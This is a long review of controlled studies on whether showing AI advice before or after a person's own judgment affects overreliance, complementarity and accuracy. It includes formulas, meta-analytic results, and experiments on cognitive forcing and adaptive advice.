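# AI Advice Shown First: Complementarity and Overreliance in Controlled Studies of Human Decisions

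## Advice first or judgment first: the two orders and how they are scored

People in medicine, finance, law and many other fields now make decisions with advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Usually, the person sees the system's answer and then makes the final decision. Researchers have run experiments on this arrangement for more than a decade. Some experiments vary whether the person sees the advice along with the problem or only after giving their own answer.

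A pathologist looks at an image of stained tissue and estimates what percentage of its cells are tumour cells. Her laboratory has software that also estimates this percentage. The laboratory can show her the software's figure, say 60%, alongside the image from the start. Or it can have her enter her own figure first, say 40%, then show her the 60% and let her revise. Her final figure may depend on the order, even with the same tissue and software.

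In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate tumour cell percentages on 20 image patches, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's predictions. Overall, the experts were more accurate with the AI. However, they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. Under time pressure these reversals were no more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The study compared aided with unaided readings, so it does not show whether the order of advice and judgment would have changed the gain or the harm.

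### The two orders

The names for the two orders come from a systematic review by Gomez and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*. In **AI-first** assistance, the person sees the problem and the AI's answer together and then decides. The term also covers the few designs that show the advice shortly before the problem. In **AI-follow** assistance, the person records a judgment, then sees the AI's answer and may revise the judgment. Other researchers call these designs concurrent and sequential, or one-step and two-step.

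Gomez and colleagues searched five databases for experiments published between 2013 and June 2023 and kept 105 articles, which contained 131 distinct interaction sequences. AI-first appeared 67 times and AI-follow 28 times. AI-first was more common in healthcare (14 to 4) and in generic tasks such as classifying images or short texts (21 to 2). The two were equally common in social media tasks such as filtering content (4 each), and AI-follow was more common only in artificial tasks such as estimating quantities (8 to 7).

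In another 25 sequences the person had to request something from the AI, and most of these requests were not optional. The person requested the answer itself in 14 of them, and could finish the task without asking in only three of those 14. True **on-demand advice**, which appears only if the person wants it, was therefore rare up to 2023. Another variant is **conditional advice**, which appears only when the person's first answer disagrees with the AI's. Designers often choose AI-follow or on-demand advice as a form of **cognitive forcing**, a step in the interface that makes people think before they can accept an answer.

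*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a newer review, found almost the opposite balance among 22 studies that measured whether people rely on AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used a judgment-first design and four used a concurrent one (some used both). Judgment-first designs are common here because the usual measures track whether advice moved a person from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse, which requires knowing the person's answer before the advice. So although AI-first is the most common interface in the literature, the most detailed evidence on reliance comes almost entirely from AI-follow studies. Publication dates may explain part of the gap, since most of the 22 studies appeared between 2023 and 2025.

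### What can go wrong in each order

**Anchoring** is the pull of the first value or answer a person sees on their final judgment. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, using anchors unrelated to the question. In a preregistered experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants estimated a quantity after reading background information, and saw an anchor either before or after that information. An index of the distance between estimate and anchor, on which lower values mean a stronger pull, averaged 0.51 when the anchor came before and 0.68 when it came after. The anchors were not AI advice, but the result is the simplest argument for expecting AI advice to weigh more heavily when shown first than the same advice given later.

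**Automation bias** is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence. It leads people either to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error) or to adopt a wrong output without checking it (a commission error). The reversals in the pathology experiment were commission errors.

The two biases often appear together in experiments and are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies. The pathologist may lean towards 60% because it was the first number she saw, or because a machine produced it. Asking for her own figure first removes the first cause but not the second, because she can still defer to the machine afterwards.

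AI-follow also brings a risk of its own, which is that the person's first answer becomes the anchor. Research on advice between people has measured this for decades with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the pathologist starts at 40%, sees 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Moving about halfway is generally sensible when advice is independent of one's own estimate and given in good faith, so people on average gave too little weight even to advisers they had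 no reason to doubt. When the adviser is an AI that is clearly more accurate than the person, the sensible weight is higher still, and keeping one's first estimate does more harm.

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared the two orders directly, with advice from people. Across five studies, participants either formed a judgment and then revised it, or saw the advice before judging. In one task they guessed a person's age from a photograph. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, people who guessed first accepted advice close to their guess and tended to ignore advice far from it. People who saw the advice first used it as a starting point and moved a little away from it, even when it was good. Rader, Soll and Larrick call this the push-away effect.

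An experiment with 1,232 participants added bad advice, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a 40-year-old man. The advice-first group stayed too close to these figures and was less accurate than the group that had guessed first. Both groups were more accurate than people who got no advice. In the age-guessing survey, the instructions led participants to believe the advice was another survey taker's answer, when it was the median of many guesses. They had less reason to trust it than most users have to trust a tested system, which limits what the results show about AI.

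**Overreliance** means accepting advice that is wrong, and **underreliance** means rejecting advice that is right. How often people follow advice doesn't determine how often they make either mistake, so the two aren't opposite ends of one scale with a correct amount of trust in the middle. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows this with arithmetic. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, that the AI is right on two thirds of them, and that a person follows it two thirds of the time. If the person rejects only wrong advice, every final answer is right. If the person rejects only right advice, a third of the final answers are right.

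These two people differ in **discrimination**, which is how well someone tells right advice from wrong advice, as distinct from how often they follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly splits the loss in an experiment into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too seldom and the other from failing to tell the cases apart. The two parts need different remedies, since a general warning about the AI's error rate may correct the first without changing the second.

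### A formula for the pair's accuracy

Three quantities are enough to score either order. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Let *r* be the share of final answers that are right when the AI is right, and *w* the share that are right when the AI is wrong. Then

final accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·w

When a question has only two possible answers, 1 − r is the rate of underreliance and 1 − w is the rate of overreliance. When there are more than two, 1 − w also includes people who reject the wrong advice but give a different wrong answer.

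The formula gives an exact condition for beating the AI. The pair's accuracy exceeds *a* only if

(1 − a)·w > a·(1 − r)

The left side counts the AI's errors that the person corrected, and the right side counts the AI's correct answers that the person changed to wrong ones. A good AI makes few errors, so the left side can't grow much. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person has nine chances to make a correct answer wrong for each chance to correct an error.

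The formula also shows when the orders tie. Suppose that AI-first gives the higher *r*, since people accept more good advice when it is in front of them from the start, and that AI-follow gives the higher *w*, since people who have thought for themselves catch more errors. Setting the two accuracies equal, with "first" and "follow" marking the order, gives

a·(r_first − r_follow) = (1 − a)·(w_follow − w_first)

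and solving for *a* gives the break-even accuracy:

a* = (w_follow − w_first) / [(w_follow − w_first) + (r_first − r_follow)]

The break-even point a* is AI-follow's advantage in *w* divided by the sum of that advantage and AI-first's advantage in *r*. AI-follow produces more right answers below a*, and AI-first produces more above it. If one order is better on both *r* and *w*, there is no break-even point, and that order produces more right answers with any AI.

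In an invented example, AI-first has *r* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.30, and AI-follow has *r* = 0.88 and *w* = 0.55. AI-follow's advantage in *w* is 0.25 and AI-first's advantage in *r* is 0.07, so the break-even is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.07), or about 0.78.

| AI alone | AI-first pair | AI-follow pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.690 | 0.748 |
| 0.80 | 0.820 | 0.814 |
| 0.90 | 0.885 | 0.847 |

When the AI is right 60% of the time, asking for a judgment first makes the pair almost six percentage points more accurate than showing the advice first. At 80% the two orders are nearly equal. At 90% the AI-first pair is almost four points more accurate than the AI-follow pair, but still less accurate than the AI alone. With these numbers, an AI-first pair is more accurate than the AI alone only until the AI's accuracy reaches about 86%, and an AI-follow pair only until it reaches about 82%.

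So which order is better and whether the pair beats the AI are separate questions. **Complementarity** means that the person with AI advice is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. **Improvement over the person alone** requires only that the person do better with advice than without it. In the first row of the table, both pairs beat the AI, but if the person alone scores 0.80, neither pair is complementary or even an improvement over the person alone.

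The break-even matters when interpreting experiments because the experimenter usually chooses *a*. To collect enough cases of wrong advice, an experimenter may set the AI's accuracy at 60% when the real product reaches 90%. The order that does better in the experiment may then do worse at the accuracy people would meet in practice. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), an unassisted first attempt beat concurrent help on brain teasers, but the AI always gave helpful answers, so the experiment could measure only *r*.

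This reweighting assumes that *r* and *w* stay constant as *a* changes, and they may not. The errors that remain in a very accurate system may be the hardest to spot, which would lower *w*. People may also check less once they learn that the system is usually right. The formula counts every error equally, though a missed cancer and a false alarm have very different consequences for a patient. The break-even accuracy is therefore a rough guide to how well a result generalizes to other accuracies, and it works best for those near the one in the experiment.

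### How often pairs beat the better partner

The standard reference on complementarity is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* It draws 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes are expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the combination was not complementary.

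Results varied widely around this average. In decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options, human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). In tasks where people create something, such as a text or an image, pairs did better (g = 0.19), but this estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes and its margin of error includes zero. The relative skill of the two partners made a larger difference. Pairs beat both partners when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when it was better alone (g = −0.54).

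One set of experiments tested two tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but the pooled data cannot test this hypothesis directly. The analysis also did not examine whether AI-first and AI-follow designs gave different results, although in more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

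Those experiments mostly used older predictive models, so their results might not hold for chatbots and other generative systems. The same three researchers have since built a successor that AI agents update on a schedule by searching for studies, screening them, extracting the numbers and computing the estimates. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes the first release, which covers only generative AI and draws 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of October 26, 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

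The second figure deserves more caution than the first. It comes from 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because few researchers measure the AI alone, while the comparison with people alone draws on 451 experiments. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20, still clearly below zero. The estimate for improvement over the person alone has a different weakness, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The human checks on the agents' work covered only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI model from another company agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong figures in the extracted data it reviewed.

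Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work. In the usual decision experiment, the person and the AI each answer the whole question, in either order, and the person then makes the final choice. The comparison across studies is exploratory, but it suggests that this format is not especially good at producing complementarity, whether AI-first or AI-follow.

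### What complementarity requires

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out the exact conditions for complementarity. For each case, they consider whether the person's own judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. They start with a rule they call agreement, under which any answer the person and the AI share becomes the final decision. The final decision can then differ from either partner's answer only when the two disagree, and complementarity reduces to two requirements.

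- Human correction: when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than not.
- Algorithmic correction: when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than not.

Under agreement, these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for complementarity. The pair beats the AI if the person corrects a wrong AI answer more often than they replace a right one with a wrong one, which is again the inequality (1 − a)·w > a·(1 − r). The pair beats the person if the AI's advice corrects the person's wrong answer more often than it leads them to abandon a right one. If the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction alone is sufficient, because it implies algorithmic correction.

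The paper applied this to seven sets of clinical data, all collected with a judgment-first procedure. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The published counts are enough to work out *a*, *r* and *w* for each study, along with two measures of which way the clinicians erred when they and the AI disagreed.

| Study | AI alone (a) | Clinicians alone | r | w | Final accuracy | Kept a wrong first answer against a right AI | Gave up a right first answer for a wrong AI |
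|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 84% | 9% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 59% | 14% |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 19% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 63% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 66% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 66% | 22% |
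| Endoscopy, colorectal | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 23% | 36% |

Clinicians and AI were complementary in three of the seven studies: the spinal X-ray, ulcerative colitis and colorectal studies. In those three, the clinicians alone were at least slightly better than the AI alone, while the AI was better in the other four. This matches the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis.

Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it. Their own counts better fit a different explanation, that clinicians mostly failed by keeping wrong first answers when the AI was right, as the advice-taking research would predict. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, clinicians in the four failures switched in only 9% to 15% of cases, less often than in two of the three successes. They were far more likely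 to keep a wrong first answer when the AI was right. In the knee MRI study, they kept 202 of 223 right answers when the AI was wrong, but also 238 of 284 wrong answers when the AI was right. These AI-follow studies had no AI-first arm, so the data cannot show whether advice from the start would have made clinicians more willing to change wrong answers, or how much it would have worsened *w*.

The agreement rule does not hold for the spinal X-rays. In 26 of 288 readings, the clinicians and the AI agreed but the final answer was different, 16 times for the worse and 10 for the better. The pair still scored about nine points higher than either partner alone. A more general theorem covers this case. For the pair to beat both partners, the surplus of good corrections over bad ones, for the person and for the AI, must exceed the net damage from overturning shared answers. Here the surpluses were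 36 and 33 readings, and the net damage was 6.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) examines fixed rules for combining partners' judgments, such as siding with whichever partner is more confident. It assumes that each partner's probabilities are calibrated, so that of all the cases to which a partner gives 70%, 70 in 100 turn out positive. The paper proves that any fixed rule that turns these probabilities into a yes or no will in some situations do worse than the least accurate partner, unless it in effect always follows the same one. The only exception is when a partner is completely certain, because a calibrated partner is then never wrong.

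A partner's confidence can be calibrated across all cases but not on the cases where the other partner disagrees. A doctor who is right 95% of the time when she says she is 95% sure may be right much less often on the patients for whom the AI gives the opposite answer. Peng and colleagues identify two features that let other methods of combining judgments succeed. Either the partners' judgments are independent, as in a vote among separate jurors, or someone has learned from past cases which partner tends to be right when they differ. Learning this requires a record of each partner's separate judgment. AI-follow produces that record because every case includes both the person's own answer and the AI's. Under AI-first, the person never gives an unaided answer, so nobody can later work out when the person would have disagreed with the AI and been right.

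## Meal choices and logic puzzles: delaying the advice to make people think

Cognitive forcing came to AI research from medicine. Many diagnostic errors come from poor reasoning rather than missing knowledge, so medical educators devised steps that interrupt a quick judgment, such as a checklist, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, or an instruction to rule out one alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether similar steps would stop people from accepting wrong advice from an AI.

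In earlier experiments, people still followed wrong AI advice when it came with an explanation, and sometimes followed it more often than without one. Designers had hoped that seeing the AI's reasons would help people notice when those reasons were bad. Buçinca and colleagues argued that people avoid the effort of checking every explanation by forming one general opinion of the AI and applying it to each case. An explanation then makes the AI look competent whether or not anyone reads it. If so, clearer explanations will change little until something makes people read them.

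### The meal experiment

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They picked both from lists of about ten items, so guessing would get each ingredient right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could decide when it would be wrong. It recognised the ingredient with the most carbohydrate on 75% of the questions. On the others it overlooked that ingredient and suggested a substitute for a different one, as if it had missed the rice on a plate and proposed replacing the chicken. The experiment compared six conditions:

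- No AI: only the photograph and the two lists.
- Explanation: the AI's suggestions appeared with the meal, along with the carbohydrate each would save and how similar its flavour was.
- Uncertainty: the same, plus a line giving the AI's confidence when it was unsure.
- On demand: the suggestions appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- Update: the person answered alone, then saw the suggestions and could change the answer.
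- Wait: a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestions appeared.

"Explanation" and "uncertainty" are AI-first designs, and "update" is AI-follow. The researchers classed "on demand", "update" and "wait" as cognitive forcing. The "wait" design doesn't record a first answer, but the researchers expected people to form a guess during the 30-second delay and check it against the AI's explanation.

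The researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 49 who mostly chose ingredients that were not on the plate and 12 who saw only designs that the paper does not report, which left 199. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, and each block used a different design. The first question in each block was practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other 12.

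| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole answer right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people with no AI found the right ingredient on 49% of the questions. People who saw the wrong advice at once scored 41 percentage points lower. Forcing designs recovered 19 of those points, so people using them found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the advice at once. Over all the questions, the forcing and AI-first groups gave almost the same number of right answers, and both scored well below the AI's own 75%.

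Forcing designs helped people when the AI was wrong but didn't improve their overall results, so they must have hurt when the AI was right. The averages imply that, on questions where the AI was right, people who saw the advice at once found the right ingredient about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for people with a forcing design. By those figures, showing the advice at once works better when the AI is right more than about 79% of the time. The same calculation for the whole answer gives about 56%, so the rounded averages can't place the break-even point precisely. Still, forcing had no clear overall benefit with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and it would compare less well with immediate advice if the AI were more accurate.

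The researchers tested the forcing designs as one group and the AI-first designs as another. They also compared the designs within each group and found no significant differences, but the paper's results tables don't give separate figures for "update", "wait" and "on demand". The number of wrong suggestions in the analysis implies roughly 44 blocks of questions per design, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference. The experiment therefore supports forcing in general, but it does not establish that answering first works better than a 30-second wait or an on-demand button.

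### How people rated the designs, and who gained

The paper is also known for reporting a trade-off between how much a design helps people and how much they like it. After each block, participants rated the system from 1 to 5. They rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but chance could explain both of these differences.

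The stronger evidence for the trade-off is a correlation. People who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong, and people who found the task harder did better. That fits the idea that making people think helps them but is unpleasant, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people who trust an AI, for whatever reason, follow its mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues also split the participants by their need for cognition, a personality measure of how much a person enjoys thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, and from 3% to 6% among people low in it, a gain too small to be reliable. They concluded that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think. On the first step of the task, however, the two groups improved by similar amounts. The share who found the right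 ingredient rose from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. Forcing seems to have helped both groups notice the error, but only the high group clearly found the best substitute more often.

Later work has mostly confirmed that the benefit varies from person to person. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes more recent experiments in which the benefit similarly depended on need for cognition. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, researchers at Beijing Normal University studied how 1,000 students used ChatGPT and found that a general willingness to think mattered more than a wish to check its claims on a particular subject.

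Forcing has also failed in a more serious setting than judging meal photographs, and on the kind of decision its advocates had in mind. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition.

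Other researchers have shown people the advice but withheld part of the explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. They saw suggested solutions with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial explanation. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

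Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested hiding the recommendation. Participants judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. To measure the evidence for a price, the study divided the probability of a feature of the house, such as its age, at that price by the feature's probability at the other prices, and took the logarithm. Positive numbers support the price and negative numbers count against it. People who saw evidence for every price made more accurate decisions and overrelied less than people who saw the prediction, though they rejected good advice slightly more often. This is the same trade-off seen when advice is delayed, although this study used no delay.

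### Logic puzzles against the clock

Forcing takes time, and some decisions have to be quick. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) compared AI-first with AI-follow, without pooling AI-follow with other forms of forcing. They cite the meal experiment as evidence that answering first reduces overreliance, but its pooled analysis can't isolate the effect of answering first, so their own comparison is the better test.

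Participants played doctors to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. One rule, for example, was that migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquilizers. Some rules led to an intermediate symptom that had to be used in another rule. Participants chose one of five medicines. Some aliens had two acceptable medicines, and the better one accounted for more of the symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, the other acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

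The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It gave one intermediate symptom as the reason for each recommendation. People worked with no AI, with AI-first, with AI-follow or with a random mix of all three. To create time pressure, the researchers put two clocks on the screen, one for the whole shift and one that counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle. When the second clock ran out, its digits turned red and went below zero, but nothing else happened.

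In an experiment with 159 people, each person alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the clocks. People who had worked with the clocks stayed fast after the clocks disappeared, so in a new experiment with 316 people, each person did a single 20-minute shift, either with the clocks or without.

| | Score, no clock | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance | Score, clock | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
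|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| AI-first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| AI-follow | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Without the clocks, the order of advice made no reliable difference to score, speed or overreliance. With them, people who saw the advice first (AI-first) overrelied more than people who answered first (AI-follow) and were 14 seconds faster on each puzzle, but their scores still did not differ reliably. At those speeds, a person could treat about 29 aliens in a shift and earn about 22 points with AI-first, compared with about 22 aliens and 17 points with AI-follow. AI-first is therefore better if the aim is to treat as many patients as possible at an acceptable standard, though there is a stronger case for AI-follow if each missed error does serious harm.

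Order may have had a weak effect without the clocks because people were already thinking hard under every design. The puzzles were new to everyone and could not be solved by habit, so forcing would have had little to add. The advice was also easy to check against the rules on the screen. *AI Watchdog* mentions five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task alone.

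Without time pressure, people in the mixed condition, who saw the advice first on only some puzzles, accepted more bad recommendations on those puzzles than people who always saw it first. Other researchers had already observed this and called it a scarcity effect, and it matters for any system that varies its help. The effect disappeared under time pressure, when overreliance was already high.

### Sorting people by how often they accept bad advice

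Swaroop and colleagues calculated each person's overreliance rate, which is how often the person gave the same answer as the AI on puzzles where its recommendation was wrong or inferior. This measure is broader than accepting wrong advice, because in half of these puzzles the recommended medicine would have worked. A person who checked the recommendation, found it acceptable and stopped looking counts as overreliant on those puzzles. The researchers then split the participants at the median rate into two groups, the overreliers and the rest.

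Group membership was fairly stable. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with and without the clocks. Personality questionnaires, including one on need for cognition, predicted group membership only weakly.

In every advice condition, the people who did not overrely reached complementarity, meaning that with the AI's help they scored higher than both the AI alone (0.70) and the people who worked without AI. Overreliers did not reach it in any condition.

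Part of this result is automatic, because people who accept fewer bad recommendations score better on the puzzles where the AI failed. To account for this, the researchers sorted people using the first half of the shift and scored them on the second. The result held, except that the difference between AI-first and no AI without the clocks became only marginally significant.

People who worked without AI saw no recommendations, so they could not be sorted by how much they relied on the advice. The comparison is therefore between the less reliant half of the participants who had AI help and everyone who worked alone. If, as seems likely, people who resist bad advice are also better at logic puzzles, they would have beaten the average unaided person even without AI. Showing complementarity in the strict sense requires the same people's unaided scores, which the experiment did not measure.

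Delaying the advice seemed to help only the participants who overrelied on it. On hard puzzles under time pressure, overreliers scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others scored about the same either way and were faster when the advice came first. These figures are exploratory and come from part of the mixed condition, but they became the basis for a system that adapts to each person.

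### Systems that choose when to show advice

An adaptive system chooses case by case whether to show its advice, withhold it or provide it on request. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used data to learn a rule for making this choice. Their participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person with a goal, a medical condition and some preferences. In a preparatory study, 142 people received random combinations of four kinds of help: none, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation on demand.

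The researchers used five facts about each question: the topic, whether the AI was right, the person's need for cognition, their score on the topic so far and their score on a starting test. An algorithm then estimated which kind of help worked best for each combination. It could be optimized for immediate accuracy or for learning, which the researchers measured with later questions that people answered alone.

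Two experiments tested the learned rules, the first on 316 new people and the second on 964. In both, the rule that aimed at accuracy beat the usual design, which shows a recommendation and explanation on every question, for people high and low in need for cognition. In the smaller experiment, people high in the trait scored 75% with this rule, against 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI. In the larger one, people low in the trait scored 77%, against 73% for the AI.

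Learning was harder to improve. In the smaller experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more under the learning rule than under the accuracy rule, but no more than people who always received a recommendation. In the larger experiment, the learned rules made no difference to learning. The researchers suspect that the larger experiment gave people too little practice, since they had cut the number of questions with help from 21 to 15.

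The accuracy gain depends on a rule that was given unrealistic information, namely whether the AI was right on each question, and that mostly withheld the advice when the AI was wrong. The researchers describe this as a simplification. It is a large one because the task had only two options, so a system that could identify its wrong suggestions could also identify the right answers. The result is best read as an upper limit on what withholding advice can achieve. A real system has to estimate its own chance of error, and will sometimes hide good advice and show bad advice.

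On-demand advice works as a forcing step only if people choose to ask for it, and the same data cast doubt on whether they will. In the preparatory study, people high in need for cognition clicked to see the AI's suggestion 52% of the time and people low in it 21% of the time, so for many people, having the button was close to having no help. Researchers have since tested on-demand advice in face matching as well.

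The larger experiment also casts doubt on the other assumption, that overreliance comes from too little thought. Among people low in need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, which suggests that they were thinking about the material. But they also overrelied more, possibly because they read the explanations carefully and were persuaded by the misleading ones.

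Adapting to overreliance itself requires identifying overreliers early. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) reused the alien puzzles and added probe questions, on which the AI deliberately gave a wrong recommendation. Among 147 people, two probes sorted 92% into the same group as their full record from the first ten minutes. That record included the probes, which makes a match more likely. Easy puzzles made better probes than hard ones, since almost anyone may follow the AI on a hard puzzle. Response times and personality scores did not improve the sorting once the probes were included.

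In the main experiment, 526 people answered two probes in about six minutes and then received one of four kinds of help for the rest of the shift. The first was a personalised rule. It showed overreliers the advice first when the AI was right or nearly right, and gave them no advice when it was wrong. Everyone else saw the advice first, except on easy puzzles where the AI was sure of its answer. On those, they had to answer before seeing the advice. The second kind of help gave each person the rule meant for the other group, the third always showed the advice first, and the fourth picked the help at random. The scores below are the difference from the AI's own score, in percentage points.

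| | Personalised | Opposite group's rule | Always AI-first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliers | +3 | −3 | −3 | −10 |
| Everyone else | +5 | +8 | +9 | +9 |
| All participants | +4 | +3 | +4 | 0 |

Overreliers clearly benefited from the personalised rule. The differences among everyone else could have been due to chance, and over all participants the personalised rule did no better than always showing the advice first. It also slowed down people who didn't overrely, from 44 seconds per puzzle when the advice always came first to 51.

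Swaroop and colleagues trace this to what people learned in their first minutes. Among people who did not overrely, those who kept seeing a random mix of help accepted 18% of the wrong recommendations, apparently because they had learned to check them, while those who switched to the personalised rule after the probes accepted 41%. This analysis was exploratory, but it implies that a designer can't treat a person's response to advice as fixed, because adjusting the advice changes the response.

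The personalised rule had the same privileged knowledge as the exercise system, since the researchers counted the AI as unsure exactly when its recommendation was wrong. Probe questions are also hard to use in practice, because someone must already know the right answer and be willing to show a working professional false advice. Airport baggage screening already includes planted tests of this kind, but a clinic would have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient.

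### Do long experiments create the problem they measure?

All of these studies gave people long runs of similar questions. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, by Zhang, Tong and colleagues, lists well-known experiments from 2019 to 2021 that found overreliance, including the meal experiment, and each had 20 to 50 tasks. People who are tired or bored may stop checking the AI's advice. If so, the experiments themselves caused part of the overreliance reported in the literature, and people who consult an AI a few times a day would overrely on it less often.

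Researchers at LMU Munich had participants read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction displayed above the text. They arranged the biographies in ten blocks of five, each with exactly one wrong prediction, to track overreliance through the series. Some people did all 50 in one sitting, while others did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. Within each group, some saw explanations and some did not. After exclusions, 47 people remained, about a dozen per condition.

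In the single sitting, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or some 13 points from the first block to the last, while the time people spent on each biography fell, as the objection predicts. But breaking the work into short sessions did not help. Overreliance also rose in short sessions with explanations, and fell slightly in those without. In the analysis by block, people with short sessions overrelied more on average, but a comparison of each person's overall rate found no reliable difference.

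The sample is too small to settle the question. The short sessions were not restful, and participants complained about how many there were. A rising trend also doesn't point to fatigue alone, since people may come to trust an AI that is right four times in five, however the work is arranged. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave open whether study design or something more basic causes the rise.

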